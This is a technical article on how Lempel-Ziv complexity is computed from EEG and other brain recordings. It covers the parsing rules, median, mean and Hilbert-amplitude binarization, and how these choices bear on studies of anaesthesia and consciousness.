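# Binarization and symbolization choices in the Lempel-Ziv complexity of neural signals

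## What does Lempel-Ziv complexity count, and why does it need symbols?

Lempel-Ziv complexity (LZ) measures how varied a string of symbols is. A program reads the string from left to right, cuts it into words that each add something new, and counts the words. Repetitive strings yield fewer words than irregular ones. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced the measure in 1976, and neuroscientists now apply it to brain recordings from people who are awake, asleep, under anaesthesia or under the influence of psychedelic drugs.

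The recordings are mostly of three kinds. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head. Intracranial electrodes, which surgeons place on or inside the brain, cover less of the brain but are closer to the source of the signal. Each method produces one series of numbers per sensor, usually at hundreds of samples a second.

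One reason for comparing the complexity of these series across states comes from theories of consciousness, which hold that each conscious scene has many parts and differs from every other scene, yet the person experiences it as a whole. In *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015) therefore expected brain activity to be more varied in a conscious person than in an unconscious one. They tested this on EEG from seven healthy volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia, and found that LZ was lower during loss of consciousness than during wakeful rest. Another reason is practical, since anaesthetists want a number for the depth of anaesthesia and doctors want a sign of awareness in patients who cannot answer. The link between complexity and consciousness has exceptions, including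 one reported in a rat study, *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*.

### The parse, step by step

The 1976 rule is called LZ76. Kaspar and Schuster (1987), in *Easily calculable measure for the complexity of spatiotemporal patterns*, explain it as a program that rebuilds the string and can only copy a piece of what it has already built or insert a new symbol. At each step, the program copies the longest piece it can and then inserts one symbol. Together these make one word, and the complexity c is the number of words.

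In the 16-symbol string 0001101001000101, the first word is 0 because nothing comes before the first symbol. The second word starts at the second symbol. The program copies the first 0, then copies the 0 it has just written, which is allowed because a copy may overlap the word being built. The sequence 001 has not occurred earlier, so the program inserts the 1 and ends the word. The program builds the remaining words in the same way.

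| Word | Longest piece the program can copy | Symbol it inserts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 001 | 00 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 1000 | 100 | 0 |
| 101 | 101 | none, the string ends |

The last word, 101, is a pure copy of the fifth to seventh symbols. The rule counts such a leftover as one more word, so c = 6. A string of all zeros has c = 2 and the alternating string 010101... has c = 3, whatever their length.

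Longer strings contain more words, so most studies divide c by a reference value. A common one is n/log₂(n), where n is the number of symbols, because the count for a random binary string approaches it as the string grows. For the example, this gives 6 × log₂(16)/16 = 1.5, which exceeds the nominal maximum of 1 because the string is too short. The program has little to copy from at the start of a string, so the early words are short and there are many of them.

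This effect shrinks very slowly as strings get longer. Lempel and Ziv's upper bound on c contains a correction term that vanishes only for infinite strings. In *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size*, Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues (2013) calculate that for binary strings the term falls to 0.1 only at about 4 × 10⁵⁰ symbols, far longer than any possible recording. We should therefore expect noisy data to give values somewhat above 1, and we can compare values fairly only between strings of equal length.

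### What the count estimates

Ziv's *Coding theorems for individual sequences* (1978) connects the compressibility of a single string with the entropy of the source that produced it. The result that matters for brain signals is that if the source is stationary and ergodic, c × log₂(n)/n tends to its entropy rate as n grows. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next symbol once all earlier symbols are known, in bits per symbol.

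*Estimating the Entropy Rate of Spike Trains via Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (Amigó, Szczepański and colleagues, 2004) defines a source as stationary if the probability of any block of symbols does not depend on where in the string the block stands. A stationary source is ergodic if averages along one long typical string agree with averages over many strings. A machine that picks either a fair coin or a two-headed coin at the start and then tosses it forever is stationary but not ergodic, because no single string shows its average behavior. For sources that are merely stationary, Ziv's theorem guarantees only that normalized LZ does not, on average, end up above the entropy rate, so it serves as a lower bound.

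Unlike source entropy, H(p), which depends only on the share of ones, p, the entropy rate also depends on the order of the symbols. Amigó and colleagues simulated a source that switches between 0 and 1 with a probability of 0.05 at each step. On average half its symbols are ones, so H(p) is one bit, but its entropy rate is only 0.286 bits because each symbol is usually the same as the last. They estimated the entropy rate from 200 symbols of this source and 200 of another with an entropy rate of 0.497 bits. Normalized LZ76 was off by at most 8 per cent, while the standard method, which tabulates the frequencies of short words and extrapolates, was off by 22 and 24 per cent. With 4,000 symbols, both methods came within about 1 per cent of the true value.

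LZ can be low because one symbol is far more common than the other or because the order of the symbols is predictable. Kaspar and Schuster separated the two causes by comparing normalized LZ with H(p), the value that a random string with unequal shares of zeros and ones tends to. Only a value below H(p) indicates a pattern.

Many papers instead interpret LZ as an approximation of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string. This interpretation is much weaker. A short program can print the binary digits of π, yet Estevez-Rams and colleagues found that their LZ76 complexity was indistinguishable from that of random strings. *When and how to use Lempel-Ziv complexity*, a guide with accompanying code, adds that the Kolmogorov complexity of a finite string shifts by a constant that depends on the machine chosen and has no upper limit. The guide prefers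 the entropy rate, with good reason, but that interpretation assumes stationarity, which EEG does not in general satisfy, according to *Complexity Measures for EEG Microstate Sequences*. In practice, researchers cut the recording into windows of a few seconds and hope that the signal changes little within each.

### One name, several parsers

Lempel and Ziv later designed two compression methods that led to the zip format. They described the first, published in 1977 (LZ77), as an adaptation of the copying procedure in their complexity paper (LZ76). The second followed in 1978 (LZ78). The three rules are related, but they do not give the same number.

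LZ76 may copy from anywhere in the string so far, whereas LZ78 keeps a dictionary and compares the current piece only with complete earlier words. LZ78 splits the 16-symbol example into seven words (0, 00, 1, 10, 100, 1000 and 101), while LZ76 splits it into six. LZW, a later variant of LZ78, starts with both single symbols in its dictionary and begins each new word with the symbol that broke the previous match. On the same string, its dictionary ends with 11 entries.

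The difference is clearest in regular strings. *Short study of the Lempel-Ziv complexity*, a notebook by the developer of a Python package for LZ, parses the alternating string 1010101010101010 into three words under a rule in the style of LZ76. Another version of the notebook uses a dictionary rule and gets seven, a count that would keep rising if the string were longer. The package is inconsistent in the same way. Its test string 1001111011000010 should return 6 according to *Fast implementation of the Lempel-Ziv complexity function* and 8 according to *Python implementation of Lempel-Ziv Complexity*, although both describe a function with the same name.

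The same confusion appears in EEG research. *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness* specifies LZ76. Schartner and colleagues refer to "a standard open source Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm", and their citation leads to an LZW routine on a programming website. Ruffini (2017), in *Lempel-Ziv complexity reference*, adapted code from the same site for EEG work but identified it as LZW. *Complexity Measures for EEG Microstate Sequences* mentions a study that took its values from LZMA2, the compressor in 7zip.

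With suitable scaling, all these counts converge on the entropy rate, but at different speeds. Amigó and colleagues found that LZ78 approached the true value much more slowly than LZ76. Absolute values from different laboratories' code are therefore not directly comparable. Differences between states seem to depend less on the implementation. Schartner and colleagues tried several implementations on their propofol data and got nearly identical results.

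### One channel or many

A recording with 25 electrodes can yield 25 complexity values or a single one. In single-channel LZ, the researcher parses each electrode's string separately, so each value reflects variety over time at one place. The researcher often then averages these values. The sleep study *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* parsed each electrode's string separately, in eight-second windows.

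Multichannel LZ, which Schartner and colleagues abbreviate as LZc, parses all channels together. The symbols form a table with one row per channel and one column per time point, and the program reads the table column by column. Suppose three channels carry the symbols 0110, 0110 and 1010. The columns are 001, 110, 111 and 000, so the string to parse is 001110111000. Schartner and colleagues used ten-second segments from 25 channels at 250 samples a second, so each string had 62,500 symbols. *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans* used the same column-by-column order with four-second windows.

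Single-channel and multichannel LZ can disagree completely. If 25 channels all carry the same random series, every single-channel value is maximal, while multichannel LZ is low because each column repeats one symbol 25 times. Schartner and colleagues confirmed with random tables that the multichannel value falls steadily as more of the rows become identical. Channels of independent noise would score highest, so a high value does not show that the channels are working together. Schartner and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, LZ of spontaneous activity measures only differentiation, but they add that in a real cortex with shared inputs, such varied activity probably requires some integration too.

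Ziv's theorem also assumes stationarity, which a multichannel string may not satisfy. Neighbouring symbols come from different electrodes, so the chance of a 1 can depend on its position in the string. The count can still be used to compare conditions with the same channels in the same order, but it is no longer a simple estimate of bits per sample.

### From numbers to symbols

Lempel and Ziv wrote about strings that were already digital. In a passage that Ruffini quotes, they said that they "do not profess to offer a new absolute measure for complexity". The physicists Kaspar and Schuster published a flow diagram for programming the parse and applied the measure to simulated systems. The cellular automata already consisted of zeros and ones, but other systems produced continuous values, so Kaspar and Schuster had to choose a threshold. For one system they marked values above the mean as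 1, and for another they used a fixed threshold of 0.5.

Biomedical researchers then faced the same problem with real signals. *When and how to use Lempel-Ziv complexity* dates the early EEG work to a 1998 study of epileptic seizures by Radhakrishnan and Gangadhar and a 2001 study of the depth of anaesthesia by Zhang, Roy and Jensen. *Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure* (Aboy, Hornero and colleagues, 2006) lists uses ranging from DNA sequences to heart rhythms and Alzheimer's disease. It says that the typical first step with physiological signals is to convert them to zeros and ones.

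The signal has to be converted to symbols because the parse depends on exact repetition, and two samples of a continuous voltage almost never have the same value. Without symbols there would be no repeats to copy, so every sample would be a new word, and the word count c would equal the number of samples n in both waking and anaesthesia. A digital amplifier rounds each sample to a whole number, which makes the alphabet finite, but with thousands of possible values and only a few thousand samples in a window, repeats longer than a sample or two would still be rare. A small alphabet makes repetition possible by giving different values the same symbol.

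The researcher decides which differences in the signal to ignore, and whatever is removed is lost to the parser. Ruffini compares digitizing to lossy compression and regards the best method as an empirical question. Even the spikes of single neurons, which look binary, require this choice. Amigó and colleagues divided time into bins and wrote 1 for any bin with at least one spike, so the string depends on the bin width.

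For EEG and similar signals there are four main families of scheme:

- Cuts at the median or mean compare each sample of the signal with a typical value for that channel and write 1 if it lies above.
- Cuts on the Hilbert amplitude first compute the momentary strength of the oscillation and then apply a threshold to that strength instead of the voltage.
- Statistical thresholds, as in the perturbational complexity index, write 1 only where the brain's response to a magnetic pulse stands out significantly from the activity before the pulse.
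- Encodings with more than two symbols divide the signal into several levels, or record the rank order of a few successive samples, an idea that goes back to the comparison of neighbouring values by Bandt and Pompe in 2002.

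## What is kept and lost when a signal is cut at its median or mean?

Most EEG studies that compute LZ use one of two thresholds, and neither is the agreed default. A median cut writes 1 for every sample above the middle value of the series, and a mean cut writes 1 for every sample above the average. *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* calls the median split standard practice, while *When and how to use Lempel-Ziv complexity* calls the mean standard. *Entropy, complexity, and spectral features of EEG signals in autism* also cuts at the mean. If the values are spread symmetrically around their center, the two thresholds coincide.

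### Where the two thresholds differ

Half the samples lie above the median, so a median cut gives equal shares of ones and zeros for any signal without ties. The source entropy H(p) is then one bit, as *Interpreting non-random signatures in biomedical signals with Lempel-Ziv complexity* points out. A low LZ complexity after a median cut can only come from the order of the symbols, whereas after a mean cut it can also come from an unequal share of ones.

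A median cut depends only on the ranks of the samples, which an increasing transformation does not change. Taking logarithms of positive data, or recording through an amplifier that compresses large voltages, therefore gives exactly the same string. With a mean cut, the string is guaranteed to stay the same only under changes of gain and offset.

The table compares median and mean cuts on a short series. The original series, 2, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 8, has a median and a mean of 4.5, so both cuts give the same string. The other rows show the series squared, the series with an artefact in place of the last sample, and the series with a drift of 10 per sample. The number of LZ76 words follows each string.

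| Series | Median cut | Mean cut |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 2, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 8 | 01010011 (4) | 01010011 (4) |
| Squared: 4, 25, 9, 36, 1, 16, 49, 64 | 01010011 (4) | 00010011 (3) |
| With artefact: 2, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 36 | 01010011 (4) | 00000001 (2) |
| With drift: 2, 15, 23, 36, 41, 54, 67, 78 | 00001111 (3) | 00001111 (3) |

Squaring skews the values and raises the mean to 25.5, just above the second sample. The artefact raises the mean to 8, above every ordinary sample, so a single bad reading turns an irregular string into a nearly constant one. Aboy and colleagues describe the median as the usual choice because outliers hardly move it.

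Skew alone affects a mean cut less than outliers do. For example, about 37 per cent of independent random values from an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, exceed the mean. Normalized LZ therefore tends to 0.95 after a mean cut, compared with 1 after a median cut. This loss is small, but some reported differences between brain states are also small. If a drug changed the signal's skew but not the rank order of its values, measured complexity would change with a mean cut but not with a median cut.

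The median's robustness can be a drawback, though, when a channel is quiet apart from a few large bursts. The median then lies in the middle of the background noise, and most of the string reflects that noise. The mean lies higher, so cutting there may separate the bursts from the background. The better choice depends on whether the researcher is interested in the bursts or the background.

Binarization also needs a rule for samples exactly at the threshold. Nagaraj and Balasubramanian (2016), in *Dynamical Complexity of Short and Noisy Time Series*, write these as 0, whereas other authors write them as 1. The choice hardly matters when voltages are finely resolved, but it does when a faulty channel sits at its lowest possible value for more than half of the window. That value is then the median, so a rule that writes 1 at the threshold turns the whole window into ones.

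*Entropy measures as indicators of connectivity paths in the human brain* (2025) compared the two thresholds directly on functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen. It computed an LZ-based entropy for each brain region and measured how far each region lay above or below a regression line, first using the mean as the threshold and then the median. The rank correlation between the two sets of deviations was 0.86 to 0.93, depending on the task, which means the overall map was similar with either threshold. Individual regions could still change rank at a correlation of 0.86, so it would be unwise to mix the two thresholds within one comparison.

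### Windows, drift and filters

As the last row of the table shows, cutting at either the median or the mean loses the fluctuations when the drift is larger than they are. The string becomes a block of zeros followed by a block of ones, with equal numbers of each if the cut is at the median.

Whether a slow wave counts as drift depends on the length of the window. Ibáñez-Molina, Lozano and colleagues (2018) analyzed two-second windows in *EEG Multiscale Complexity in Schizophrenia During Picture Naming*. A wave with an eight-second cycle completes only a quarter of a cycle in that time, so it looks much like a slope. In a one-minute window, it would be an ordinary oscillation.

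LZ also depends on whether the threshold is computed from each window or from the whole recording. With one threshold for the whole recording, a slow rise in the baseline makes the early windows mostly zeros and the late ones mostly ones. This drift alone lowers LZ at both ends, whatever the faster activity is doing. Using each window's own median restores the balance of zeros and ones, but any slope inside the window remains.

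Researchers therefore usually remove slow changes before the cut. Aboy and colleagues high-pass filtered intracranial pressure recordings at 0.5 Hz. The rat study *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* subtracted straight-line fits computed in overlapping ten-second windows. *Spectral Slope and Lempel–Ziv Complexity as Robust Markers of Brain States* computed LZ in four-second windows of 1,000 samples on two versions of the signal, one filtered to 1 to 45 Hz and the other to 30 to 45 Hz. The two versions can give very different strings because the filter determines which of the remaining oscillations is largest.

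### Sign changes in a Gaussian signal

For a Gaussian signal centered on zero, there is an exact but partial answer to how much of the signal's order the binary string keeps. The mean and median are both zero, so a 1 marks a positive sample.

Scale the signal to a variance of one and let r be the correlation between neighbouring samples. Two neighbours then behave like

X₁ = A and X₂ = rA + √(1 − r²) B,

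where A and B are independent standard Gaussian values. Picture A and B as the coordinates of a point in the plane. All directions from the origin are equally likely. X₁ changes sign along one line through the origin and X₂ along another, and the angle between the two lines is arccos(r). The signs of X₁ and X₂ differ only when the point falls into one of two opposite wedges, each with that angle. Together the wedges take up 2 arccos(r) of the full circle of 2π, so

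probability of a sign change = arccos(r)/π.

In *Number of Sign Changes*, Finch (2019) derives the same probability differently. He credits Rice (1945) with proving that a series of n samples has an average of (n − 1) arccos(r)/π sign changes.

This probability limits how high the entropy rate of the string can be. The string can be rebuilt from its first symbol and the positions of all the switches, so it cannot be less predictable than its switches. If the switches were independent of each other, the entropy rate would be the binary entropy of the switching probability. Any pattern in the timing of the switches lowers it.

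| Correlation r between neighbours | Probability of a switch | Ceiling on entropy rate (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

LZ computed from a short window can exceed this ceiling, while the true entropy rate can be far below it. A 10 Hz sine wave sampled 250 times a second has a correlation of 0.97 between neighbouring samples, and its binary sequence switches on 8 per cent of steps, which gives a ceiling of 0.40 bits. But the switches come at regular intervals, so the entropy rate is zero.

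The sampling rate affects the ceiling by changing r, the correlation between neighbouring samples. Suppose the correlation of a signal decays exponentially with time and r is 0.8 at 250 samples a second. At 500 samples a second, r is √0.8, or about 0.89, and the ceiling drops from 0.73 to 0.60 bits per symbol. The brain activity is the same, but each new symbol is easier to predict. Two laboratories with different sampling rates should therefore not compare their LZ values directly, even if their methods are otherwise identical.

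The same geometry works for samples any number of steps apart. With a long enough string from a Gaussian signal, one could count how often symbols k steps apart differ and calculate the signal's correlation at that distance. Repeating this for each k recovers the whole autocorrelation function, and with it the shape of the power spectrum. The overall size of the signal and the height of each peak are lost. If the signal is not Gaussian, recovering the autocorrelation function this way is not guaranteed to work.

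### Why a slow wave hides a fast one

Retaining the spectrum in principle does not mean that each rhythm has a fair influence on the word count. Take a slow sine wave of size 1 and add a fast one of size 0.2. The fast wave can change the sign of the sum only where the slow wave lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Everywhere else the slow wave is too far from zero. The share of time that a sine wave spends in this band is

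(2/π) × arcsin(0.2) ≈ 0.13.

For the other 87 per cent of the time, the string is the same as it would be without the fast wave. The fast wave can affect the string a third of the time if it is half the size of the slow wave, and 6 per cent of the time if it is a tenth of the size.

Suppose the slow wave has a frequency of 1 Hz and the fast one 20 Hz. The sum passes through the narrow band twice a second, for about 64 milliseconds each time, which is little more than one cycle of the fast wave. It can cross zero at most three times per passage, so the string switches at most six times a second. The fast wave alone would produce 40 switches a second.

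EEG has this imbalance, since slow rhythms are usually larger than fast ones. *Multiscale Lempel–Ziv complexity for EEG measures* (Ibáñez-Molina, Iglesias-Parro and colleagues, 2015) showed that LZ after a median cut neglects the rapid rhythms of the EEG. *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness* warns that a mean or median cut may bias LZ toward low frequencies, but uses the median anyway. One remedy is to replace the fixed threshold with moving medians of different widths, though *Generalized multiscale Lempel–Ziv complexity of cyclic alternating pattern during sleep* finds that the original version of this method still neglects rapid rhythms.

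The large slow waves that appear in deep sleep and anaesthesia would lower LZ even if the fast activity stayed the same, because they keep the signal away from the threshold most of the time. Such a drop would reflect the slow waves, but it would not show that the fast activity had become less varied. High-pass filtering before the cut can help to distinguish added slow waves from a change in the fast activity.

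### What LZ responds to in test signals

Aboy and colleagues set out to describe LZ in standard signal-processing terms. They built artificial signals with known properties and usually computed LZ in ten-second windows that overlapped by 90 per cent. Their main finding was that LZ increases with bandwidth, the range of frequencies a signal contains. LZ was about 1 for white noise, which contains all frequencies equally, and about 0.8 and 0.5 for two kinds of noise with narrower bandwidths.

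White noise had the same LZ whatever its power, and whether its distribution was Gaussian or uniform. This is because making the noise stronger moves no sample across the threshold, and independent samples from any continuous distribution become fair coin tosses when cut at the median. When noise was added to a regular oscillation, however, LZ rose with the noise's power, because stronger noise pushes the sum across the threshold more often.

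LZ also rose when the frequencies of a nearly periodic signal became more variable, even when the change was hard to see in a plot of its frequencies over time. The authors therefore interpret LZ as a measure of how much the heart rate varies in pressure signals, where the heartbeat supplies the main rhythm. They give typical values of 0.05 to 0.3 for such signals. In their recordings from patients with brain injuries, LZ fell as the pressure inside the skull became dangerously high.

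They also generated 5,000 examples each of four kinds of noise to see how much LZ varies by chance. It varied more when the bandwidth was narrower. A slow, regular signal therefore gives a lower and less certain value for the same window length, which is a good reason to average over many windows in states such as deep sleep.

Aboy and colleagues found it surprising that a simple threshold leaves enough information to estimate bandwidth. The sign-change formula makes this less surprising, because neighbouring samples are highly correlated when a signal is confined to a narrow band of low frequencies, so the binary sequence has few switches and many repeats.

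They also reported that LZ does not depend on the number of harmonics in a periodic signal, that it increases with the frequency of a sine wave, and that amplitude modulation does not increase it. Balasubramanian, Prabhu and Nagaraj (2013), in *Comment on 'Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure'*, disagreed with all three conclusions.

Balasubramanian and colleagues objected to the harmonics test, whose signal consisted of four periodic pieces with increasing numbers of frequency components. After a median cut, the signal gave the same string as a single pure sine wave lasting the full 40 seconds, so LZ could not have changed as components were added. They designed another signal with the same numbers of components but different amplitudes, so that the extra components altered the string, and LZ rose with each addition.

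The argument about amplitude modulation is similar. Multiplying a wave centered on zero by a factor that is always positive changes its size but not its sign. The original test used such a signal, so the string was the same before and after modulation. Balasubramanian and colleagues chose a modulation that changed the string and obtained higher complexity values throughout. A modulation can change the string when, for instance, the factor becomes negative and inverts the wave.

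Aboy and colleagues used a sine wave whose frequency increased from 0.5 to 5 Hz. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that complexity rose with frequency between 0.1 and 1 Hz but showed no clear trend between 5 and 50 Hz. A steady sine wave has an entropy rate of zero at any frequency, so there is no reason to expect a general law relating complexity to frequency. The rise at low frequencies probably has to do with how few cycles fit into a window.

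The critics are right that these tests could not support such general statements. But the threshold explains both sides' results, so they disagree less than it appears. LZ responds to harmonics and modulation only if they move samples across the threshold. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that LZ users should keep in mind that it depends on the threshold, the sampling period and the length of the series, but they leave the exact form of that dependence open.

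### Does LZ add anything to autocorrelation?

If LZ after a median cut mostly follows the correlation between neighbouring samples, a researcher could measure that correlation directly, without converting the signal to symbols. Montoya, Cifre and colleagues (2026) argue in *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function* that for typical EEG recordings, LZ may provide no more information than standard correlation methods.

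Montoya and colleagues began with simulated strings of zeros and ones, which need no threshold. In the simplest case, a Markov chain, each symbol depends only on the one before it. The chain switches between zero and one with probability (1 − AC1)/2, where AC1 is the correlation between neighbouring symbols. They varied AC1 from 0.6 to 0.95 and averaged over 64 runs at each setting. LZ fell steadily as AC1 rose, following the binary entropy of the switching probability but staying somewhat above it, as expected for strings of finite length.

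For this chain the result is nearly a mathematical necessity, because AC1 completely determines the entropy rate. The paper therefore also tested strings with long-range correlations, taken from a random Cantor set, a fractal built by repeatedly halving an interval and keeping each piece with a fixed probability. LZ still fell as AC1 rose, but the relation was less linear.

In the simulations, AC1 is the correlation within the binary string, which is weaker than the correlation r of the signal before the cut. For a Gaussian signal it equals (2/π) arcsin(r), so an r of 0.8 becomes 0.59. Using 0.8 in the formula for the chain would give an entropy rate of 0.47 bits, but the correct upper bound is 0.73 bits. Montoya and colleagues computed AC1 from the voltages in their EEG analyses, so the formula does not apply to those results unchanged.

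The first EEG data set came from 51 people who saw happy faces, with 32 trials per person and 46 electrodes. The signals were filtered to the alpha band, 8 to 13 Hz, and cut at the median. LZ and AC1 were computed for each trial in the first 100 milliseconds, before the picture appeared, and in the last 200 milliseconds. In both periods, trials with a higher AC1 had a lower LZ, and the relation was roughly linear within each participant and across all participants.

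The second data set was a 53-channel EEG recording from one person, in five-minute periods with eyes open or closed. The two conditions formed separate clusters of points. With eyes closed, when the EEG is more synchronized, AC1 was higher and LZ lower. The two measures also moved in opposite directions over time across 75-second windows.

The alpha filter makes this a fairly easy test. A signal confined to 8 to 13 Hz is close to a single wave whose frequency varies slightly, and that frequency sets both the correlation between neighbouring samples and the number of switches. In the first data set, samples are also only half a millisecond apart. At that lag, the correlation for a steady wave falls from 0.9997 at 8 Hz to 0.9992 at 13 Hz, so AC1 can reflect very little besides frequency. Most studies of consciousness apply LZ to a much wider band, where several rhythms affect when the signal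 crosses the threshold. The second data set is also limited because it comes from a single person.

Montoya and colleagues caution that LZ and autocorrelation are not mathematically equivalent, that one coefficient cannot represent higher-order correlations, and that the relation varied between kinds of signal. They also accept that LZ may sometimes capture structure that linear statistics miss. For example, the 10 Hz sine wave has the same correlation between neighbouring samples as a noisy signal in which each sample is 0.97 times the last plus fresh noise. But the noisy signal switches irregularly, so its entropy rate is above zero, while the sine's is zero.

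A full autocorrelation function would separate these two signals, because the sine's correlation keeps returning to 1 while the noise's fades away. This supports the paper's practical advice to check a change in LZ against autocorrelation and other simple statistics before giving it a special meaning. The check takes little effort for signals cut at the median or mean, and a study that omits it leaves open whether its complexity result merely reflects a change in the power spectrum.

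## What changes when the cut is made on the Hilbert amplitude?

A median or mean cut records whether the voltage is high or low at each moment. Schartner and colleagues instead applied the threshold to the momentary strength of the oscillation in each channel, and later studies of sleep, anaesthesia and ketamine used the same or a similar method. A sample becomes a 1 when the oscillation is strong, even if the voltage at that instant is zero or negative.

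### The analytic signal

One sample cannot show how strong an oscillation is. A sine wave passes through zero twice per cycle although its strength never changes. The Hilbert transform supplies a second value for each instant by shifting every frequency component of the signal by a quarter of a cycle, without changing its size. The analytic signal combines the two values in one complex number,

z(t) = x(t) + i y(t),

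where x is the recorded signal and y is its Hilbert transform. We can picture z as a point in a plane with x and y as its coordinates. For a steady wave of size A, the point moves around a circle of radius A. Its distance from the origin is the Hilbert amplitude, or envelope,

a(t) = √(x(t)² + y(t)²),

and its angle is the phase.

This distance matches the everyday idea of strength only under certain conditions, one of which is that the signal has a mean of zero. The Hilbert transform of a constant is zero, so an offset shifts the circle sideways. If a steady wave has an amplitude of 1 and an offset of 0.5, the distance from the origin swings between 0.5 and 1.5 in every cycle. Researchers avoid this by subtracting the mean, and usually a linear trend, before the transform.

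The signal should also occupy a narrow band of frequencies. Suppose a rhythm of frequency f varies in strength, so that x(t) = m(t) cos(2πft). The Hilbert amplitude exactly equals m(t) if m(t) is never negative and contains only frequencies below f. A 10 Hz rhythm that rises and falls in strength once a second easily meets this condition.

Unfiltered EEG contains many rhythms at once, so there is no single f. Take the earlier example of a 1 Hz wave of size 1 with a 20 Hz wave of size 0.2 on top. Both are steady, but the amplitude of their sum is

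a(t) = √(1.04 + 0.4 cos(2π × 19t)),

which swings between 0.8 and 1.2 nineteen times a second. The swings come from interference between the two waves, and neither wave is getting stronger or weaker.

Cutting on the amplitude also lets the fast wave shape the whole string. The amplitude crosses its mean 38 times a second, whereas the string cut on the voltage switched at most six times a second because the slow wave hid the fast one. This benefit is probably smaller in real EEG, where slow activity varies in strength and keeps the amplitude away from the threshold part of the time.

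For Gaussian noise, which is a more realistic comparison, cutting the signal at zero gives an average number of switches per second equal to twice the root mean square frequency of the power spectrum. Cutting the Hilbert amplitude at its mean gives 2π exp(−π/4), or about 2.9, times the standard deviation of the spectrum in hertz. Unlike the first rate, this one depends only on the width of the band and not on where the band lies.

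| Gaussian noise | Switches per second, cut at zero | Switches per second, cut at mean amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 Hz, equal power at all frequencies | 21 | 4 |
| 1 to 45 Hz, power proportional to 1/f | 33 | 33 |
| 1 to 45 Hz, power proportional to 1/f² | 13 | 16 |

In the narrow band, the amplitude changes slowly, so its binary string switches between 0 and 1 much less often than the voltage string. In the wide bands, which resemble unfiltered EEG, the amplitude string switches as often as the voltage string or slightly more often, so its ones are hard to describe as bursts of any particular rhythm.

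In *Ketamine and sleep modulate neural complexity dynamics in cats*, Pascovich, Castro‐Zaballa and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of five cats. They cut the voltage at zero rather than using the Hilbert amplitude, because the Hilbert transform of a very broadband signal is hard to interpret without band-pass filtering.

Schartner and colleagues analyzed their propofol data with and without filtering. On the broadband signal, LZ was clearly higher in wakeful rest than under anaesthesia in six of the seven volunteers. After filtering, this held for six volunteers in the gamma band (30 to 70 Hz) and for five in each of the delta (1 to 4 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz) and beta (13 to 30 Hz) bands. In the theta band (4 to 8 Hz), it held for only one, and two showed the opposite. The broadband result therefore does not depend entirely on using the Hilbert amplitude of a broadband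 signal, which has no clear meaning, though filtering to gamma only partly solves that problem because the band is still wide.

### From amplitude to string

The procedure of Schartner and colleagues has five steps:

1. Clean the recording. They removed artefacts and mains noise, and subtracted from each electrode a weighted sum of its neighbours' activity, which makes the signal more local. They then removed the linear trend and baseline from each ten-second segment.
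2. Compute the Hilbert amplitude of each channel at every time point.
3. Average each channel's amplitude over the segment. This mean is the channel's threshold.
4. Write 1 wherever the amplitude exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The result is a table of 25 rows (channels) and 2,500 columns (time points).
5. Join the columns into one string, parse it, and divide the word count by the count for a shuffled copy.

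The method grew out of the perturbational complexity index (PCI), whose threshold comes from the activity before a magnetic pulse. Schartner and colleagues say they used a different threshold because their data were resting rather than event-related. A resting recording has no pulse, so it has no pre-pulse activity to use as a baseline.

Because each channel has its own threshold, a channel's overall amplitude has no effect on the string. If anaesthesia doubled a channel's amplitude uniformly across a segment, the threshold would double too and every symbol would stay the same. As Schartner and colleagues note, all channels are equally active by design. The string records when each channel's amplitude is above its own threshold, but not whether one region is much quieter than another.

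### Bursts instead of signs

Suppose a 10 Hz wave alternates between half a second of high amplitude and half a second of low amplitude. Cutting the wave at zero produces 20 switches a second, with no trace of the bursts. If the cut is instead made on the Hilbert amplitude, at its mean, the sequence switches twice a second and the individual cycles are lost. An amplitude cut therefore picks up the kind of amplitude modulation that Aboy and colleagues found had no effect on LZ after a median cut.

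The amplitude cut can miss irregular timing. If a wave keeps a constant size while its frequency drifts slowly, the timing of its sign changes becomes irregular, but its amplitude hardly changes. If the wave is perfectly steady, its amplitude equals its mean at every sample, and rounding errors determine which samples become ones. The resulting string looks irregular for no physiological reason. Real recordings are never that regular, but a simulated sine wave can be, which makes it a poor test signal for this method.

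The two cuts also represent relations between channels differently. Inverting a signal changes the sign of every sample but not the Hilbert amplitude. Two electrodes on opposite sides of the same source can record opposite voltages, which give opposite binary rows after a cut at zero and identical rows after an amplitude cut. If one channel follows another with a delay of a quarter of a cycle, their signs differ half the time, but their amplitudes rise and fall almost together as long as the bursts last many cycles.

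Multichannel LZ computed on the amplitude is therefore low when signals from different regions strengthen and weaken together, whether or not their waves are in phase. LZ computed on the voltage also depends on the timing of the waves within each cycle. A drug that disturbed only this timing could raise the voltage value and leave the amplitude value unchanged, so the two can differ without either being wrong.

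### Another measure on the same table

The table of zeros and ones can also yield amplitude coalition entropy (ACE), which Schartner and colleagues adapted from work by Shanahan. Each column shows which channels are active at one moment, and this set of channels is a coalition. ACE measures how evenly the time points are spread over the different coalitions. If p(k) is the share of time points with coalition k, the entropy is

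−Σ p(k) log₂ p(k),

which the researchers then divide by the value for a shuffled table.

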